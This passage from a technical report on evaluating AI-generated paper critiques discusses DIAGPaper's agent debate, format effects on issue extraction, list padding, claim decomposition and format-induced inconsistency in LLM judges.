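In DIAGPaper, each reviewer agent looks for weaknesses under one criterion, and an author agent then checks every weakness against the full paper. The author agent labels each one fully valid, partially valid or invalid, and rates how well the paper's text supports it. The two agents can argue for up to three rounds. The system then drops weaknesses with too little support, keeping about 40% on average.

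The system ranks the remaining weaknesses by

$$s_w = 0.5\,\text{Imp} + 0.3\,\text{valid} + 0.2\,\text{evid}$$

where valid and evid come from the author agent. Imp is the frequency of the weakness's category in meta-reviews, which summarise the reviews and recommend a decision, divided by its frequency in individual reviews. Zou and colleagues estimated it from more than 15,000 conference papers. A category that meta-reviewers often repeat probably matters more for the decision. But every weakness in a category gets the same value, so half of the formula can't distinguish a fatal flaw in a method from a quibble about it.

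The tests used 100 papers for which area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee a paper's review, had marked each part of the human reviews as valid or invalid. Measured against the valid parts, DIAGPaper had a precision of 51.2% and a recall of 52.3%, compared with 44.1% and 49.7% for GPT-4o alone. Its $F_1$ score was 50.2, compared with GPT-4o's 46.2. Removing the author agent reduced DIAGPaper's score to 45.2, while removing the ranking reduced it only to 48.5. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the author agent checking each point against the paper.

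DIAGPaper produces critiques and doesn't compare other systems, but an evaluator could use its check on extracted issues. The evaluator should run the check the same way for every system's issues, with the same number of rounds. Because the check is a debate, a persuasive author agent could get a valid criticism dropped. Zou and colleagues also found that DIAGPaper's most common failure was criticizing papers for lacking work they couldn't reasonably include, such as extra large-scale experiments. A judge that checks only whether something is missing from the paper would accept such criticisms.

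### How form affects extraction

Extraction removes a presentation confound only if the extractor finds the same points in every format, and points are easier to separate in a list. *LongRecall* (2025), a method for measuring recall in long answers, can separate list entries with simple rules that match numbers, bullets and colons. Prose has no such markers, so the extractor has to infer where one point ends and the next begins. A system that writes numbered lists may therefore get credit for more of its points than one that puts the same points into paragraphs.

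The extractor's instructions can also lead it to list issues that nobody raised. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, asked eight open-weight models to list items from documents that contained fewer items than the requested minimum. Stating the minimum raised the share of lists that were too long from 34.5% to 55.4%. One email contained a single request, and the prompt asked for at least three. The model listed the request, a sentence that asked for nothing, and the sign-off.

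Requiring quotations would not have caught these extra entries, because the sentences were in the email. Overall, about half of the added entries passed a check that they occurred in the source. Telling the models that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more real items. Sending back a list with an error message saying it was too short increased padding, from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B. If an evaluator asked for at least five issues per report, A's three and B's four could both become five, hiding the difference between them. It is better not to set a minimum, and to check that each entry is an issue as well as a real quotation.

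How finely an extractor divides the text can considerably change how many claims it returns. *Peerify* (2026) ran several extractors on the same peer reviews. Fenice returned 739 claims and covered 54% of the claims on a reference list, while Gemma returned 2,464 and covered 76%. Gemma therefore returned more than three times as many claims but covered only about 1.4 times as much of the list. Its reported $F_1$ score implies that its precision was about the same as Fenice's, so it probably split claims more finely or repeated them.

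*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore also changes with the method used to split text into claims. With one method, the original sentences supported only 86% of the resulting claims, and the paper recommends discarding the rest. *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that precision in its own test can drop even when every claim is correct, because a narrow claim may match nothing on a reference list of broader ones.

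Even with the same instructions for every system, one extractor may split the same content differently depending on its layout. It might count "the sample is small, unrepresentative and poorly described" as one issue in prose but as three issues in bullet points. The instructions should define an issue independently of layout, for example as a problem that a single change to the paper could fix.

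### When the links between points disappear

A list of issues can also lose the argument that connected them. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, using 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They had a model split each summary into events and retell the same events in a different order to make the story misleading. In one retelling, a man's violence appears to result from his partner's evening out with someone else, although the violence came first.

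They then measured how often a method scored an accurate summary above a misleading one, where chance gives 50%. FactScore, which checks each fact separately, did so 50.45% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. The same model did so 64.23% of the time when it read the whole summary at once. Neither result is good, but splitting the text left the method almost no better than chance at detecting this kind of error. A version that also checks the order of events did more than 8% better than the existing piece-by-piece methods.

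In a critique, the links between points are usually logical. One critique might say that a study had few participants and that its failure to find an effect is therefore inconclusive. Another might state both points without saying that the second follows from the first. Issue extraction would give them the same score, although the first explains the problem better. The evaluator can add a field to each issue for the other issues it depends on, and have the judge check those links too.

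Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by extracting the style instead of the content. A trained model identifies features such as verbosity in a research idea and passes them to the judge with an instruction not to reward them. The judge still reads the original text, with its argument intact. But the method depends on the judge following the instruction, and judges in earlier experiments still reacted to padding and bold claims after prompts had told them not to.

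### Testing the extractor with one content in two forms

An extractor needs to be tested for presentation effects, just as a judge does. The evaluator can start from a list of issues and have a model write them up in two formats, such as a debate transcript and plain prose, or bullet points and paragraphs. After a person checks that both versions contain every issue, the extractor reads each version separately. Starting from a list rather than rewriting an existing report means the evaluator knows exactly what the extractor should find.

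Suppose 20 such critiques contain 100 issues, and the extractor finds 95 of them in the bulleted versions and 83 in the paragraphs. A system that writes bullets would then appear to have 12 points higher recall than one that found the same problems but wrote paragraphs. The evaluator should also count entries that were not on the original list, since the debate version might produce more of them. Running the extractor twice on identical text shows how much of the difference could be chance.

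Testing on real reports also matters, because critiques written from a list may be unusually easy to split into separate points. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal issues from court judgments, compares the output with an annotator's list. The annotator marks each extracted issue as present or absent, counts the issues that the extraction missed, and notes whether an issue is too specific or too general. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) automates the search for missing content. It divides the source text into small elements and asks a model to judge, without outside knowledge, whether the extracted claims cover each one.

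The people who check the lists should not know which system wrote the text. *Ask Again* (2026) studies how much the lists in AI search answers change from one request to the next. Two annotators checked 180 extracted lists without seeing which search engine had produced each response. They agreed on 178, but Cohen's kappa was 0 because one annotator had marked every list as correct. That annotator may have been right almost every time, or may not have been looking closely. Removing an item from a few lists beforehand would show whether the annotators notice mistakes.

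### The judge's own answer format

After extraction, a judge still has to give its verdict on each issue in some format, and the format can change the verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma-3-12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

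To find out where this inconsistency arises, they traced which internal parts of five open-weight models affected the verdict. Each model judged the same items in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as yes/no or true/false. The researchers call the parts that mattered for both formats the Latent Evaluator. Other parts, mostly near the end of the network, mattered for only one format and turned the judgment into a number or a label. Disabling the shared parts destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, it generally harmed performance on knowledge questions less than disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts did.

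If the shared parts hold the judgment, copying their activity from one prompt to another should transfer the verdict too. Feldhus and colleagues recorded this activity while a model gave a top rating, then inserted it while the same model answered a question it would normally answer with no. The table shows how often the answer became positive. It leaves out two tasks for which several models had few usable examples.

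| Model | Whether one sentence follows from another | Sentence similarity | Sentiment of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0% | 5.1% | 31.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.7% | 96.8% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2% | – | 0.0% |

The transfer worked almost perfectly for Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks, but rarely for most of the others. The researchers think it failed because the final parts of the network do not accept a pattern taken from another format. They acknowledge that the inserted pattern could instead be specific to ratings in those cases, though some of their other experiments suggest that the final parts are responsible. The idea of one judgment with two separate readouts is therefore well supported for one small model and more tentative for the rest. All five models are also much smaller than the frontier models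 that many evaluators now use as judges.

The boy-and-lake example isn't strictly a contradiction either, because 3 is the middle of the scale and could correspond to either yes or no. In practice, if a judge finds an issue borderline, a small nudge from the issue's wording could flip its label between valid and invalid, which adds or removes the whole point for that issue. On a 1–5 scale, the same nudge might change nothing or move the score by one step.

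Where the judge model reveals its probabilities, an evaluator can use the average rating instead of the single most likely one:

$$\text{EV} = \sum_{r=1}^{5} r \cdot P(r)$$

Suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to severity ratings of 3, 4 and 5. The most likely rating is 3, but the average is 3.85. If a slight change in wording moved 0.05 from 3 to 4, the most likely rating would jump to 4, while the average would rise only to 3.90. Many commercial models don't show these probabilities. In that case, the evaluator can ask for both a rating and a yes-or-no verdict, in separate calls, and check whether the same system wins under each.
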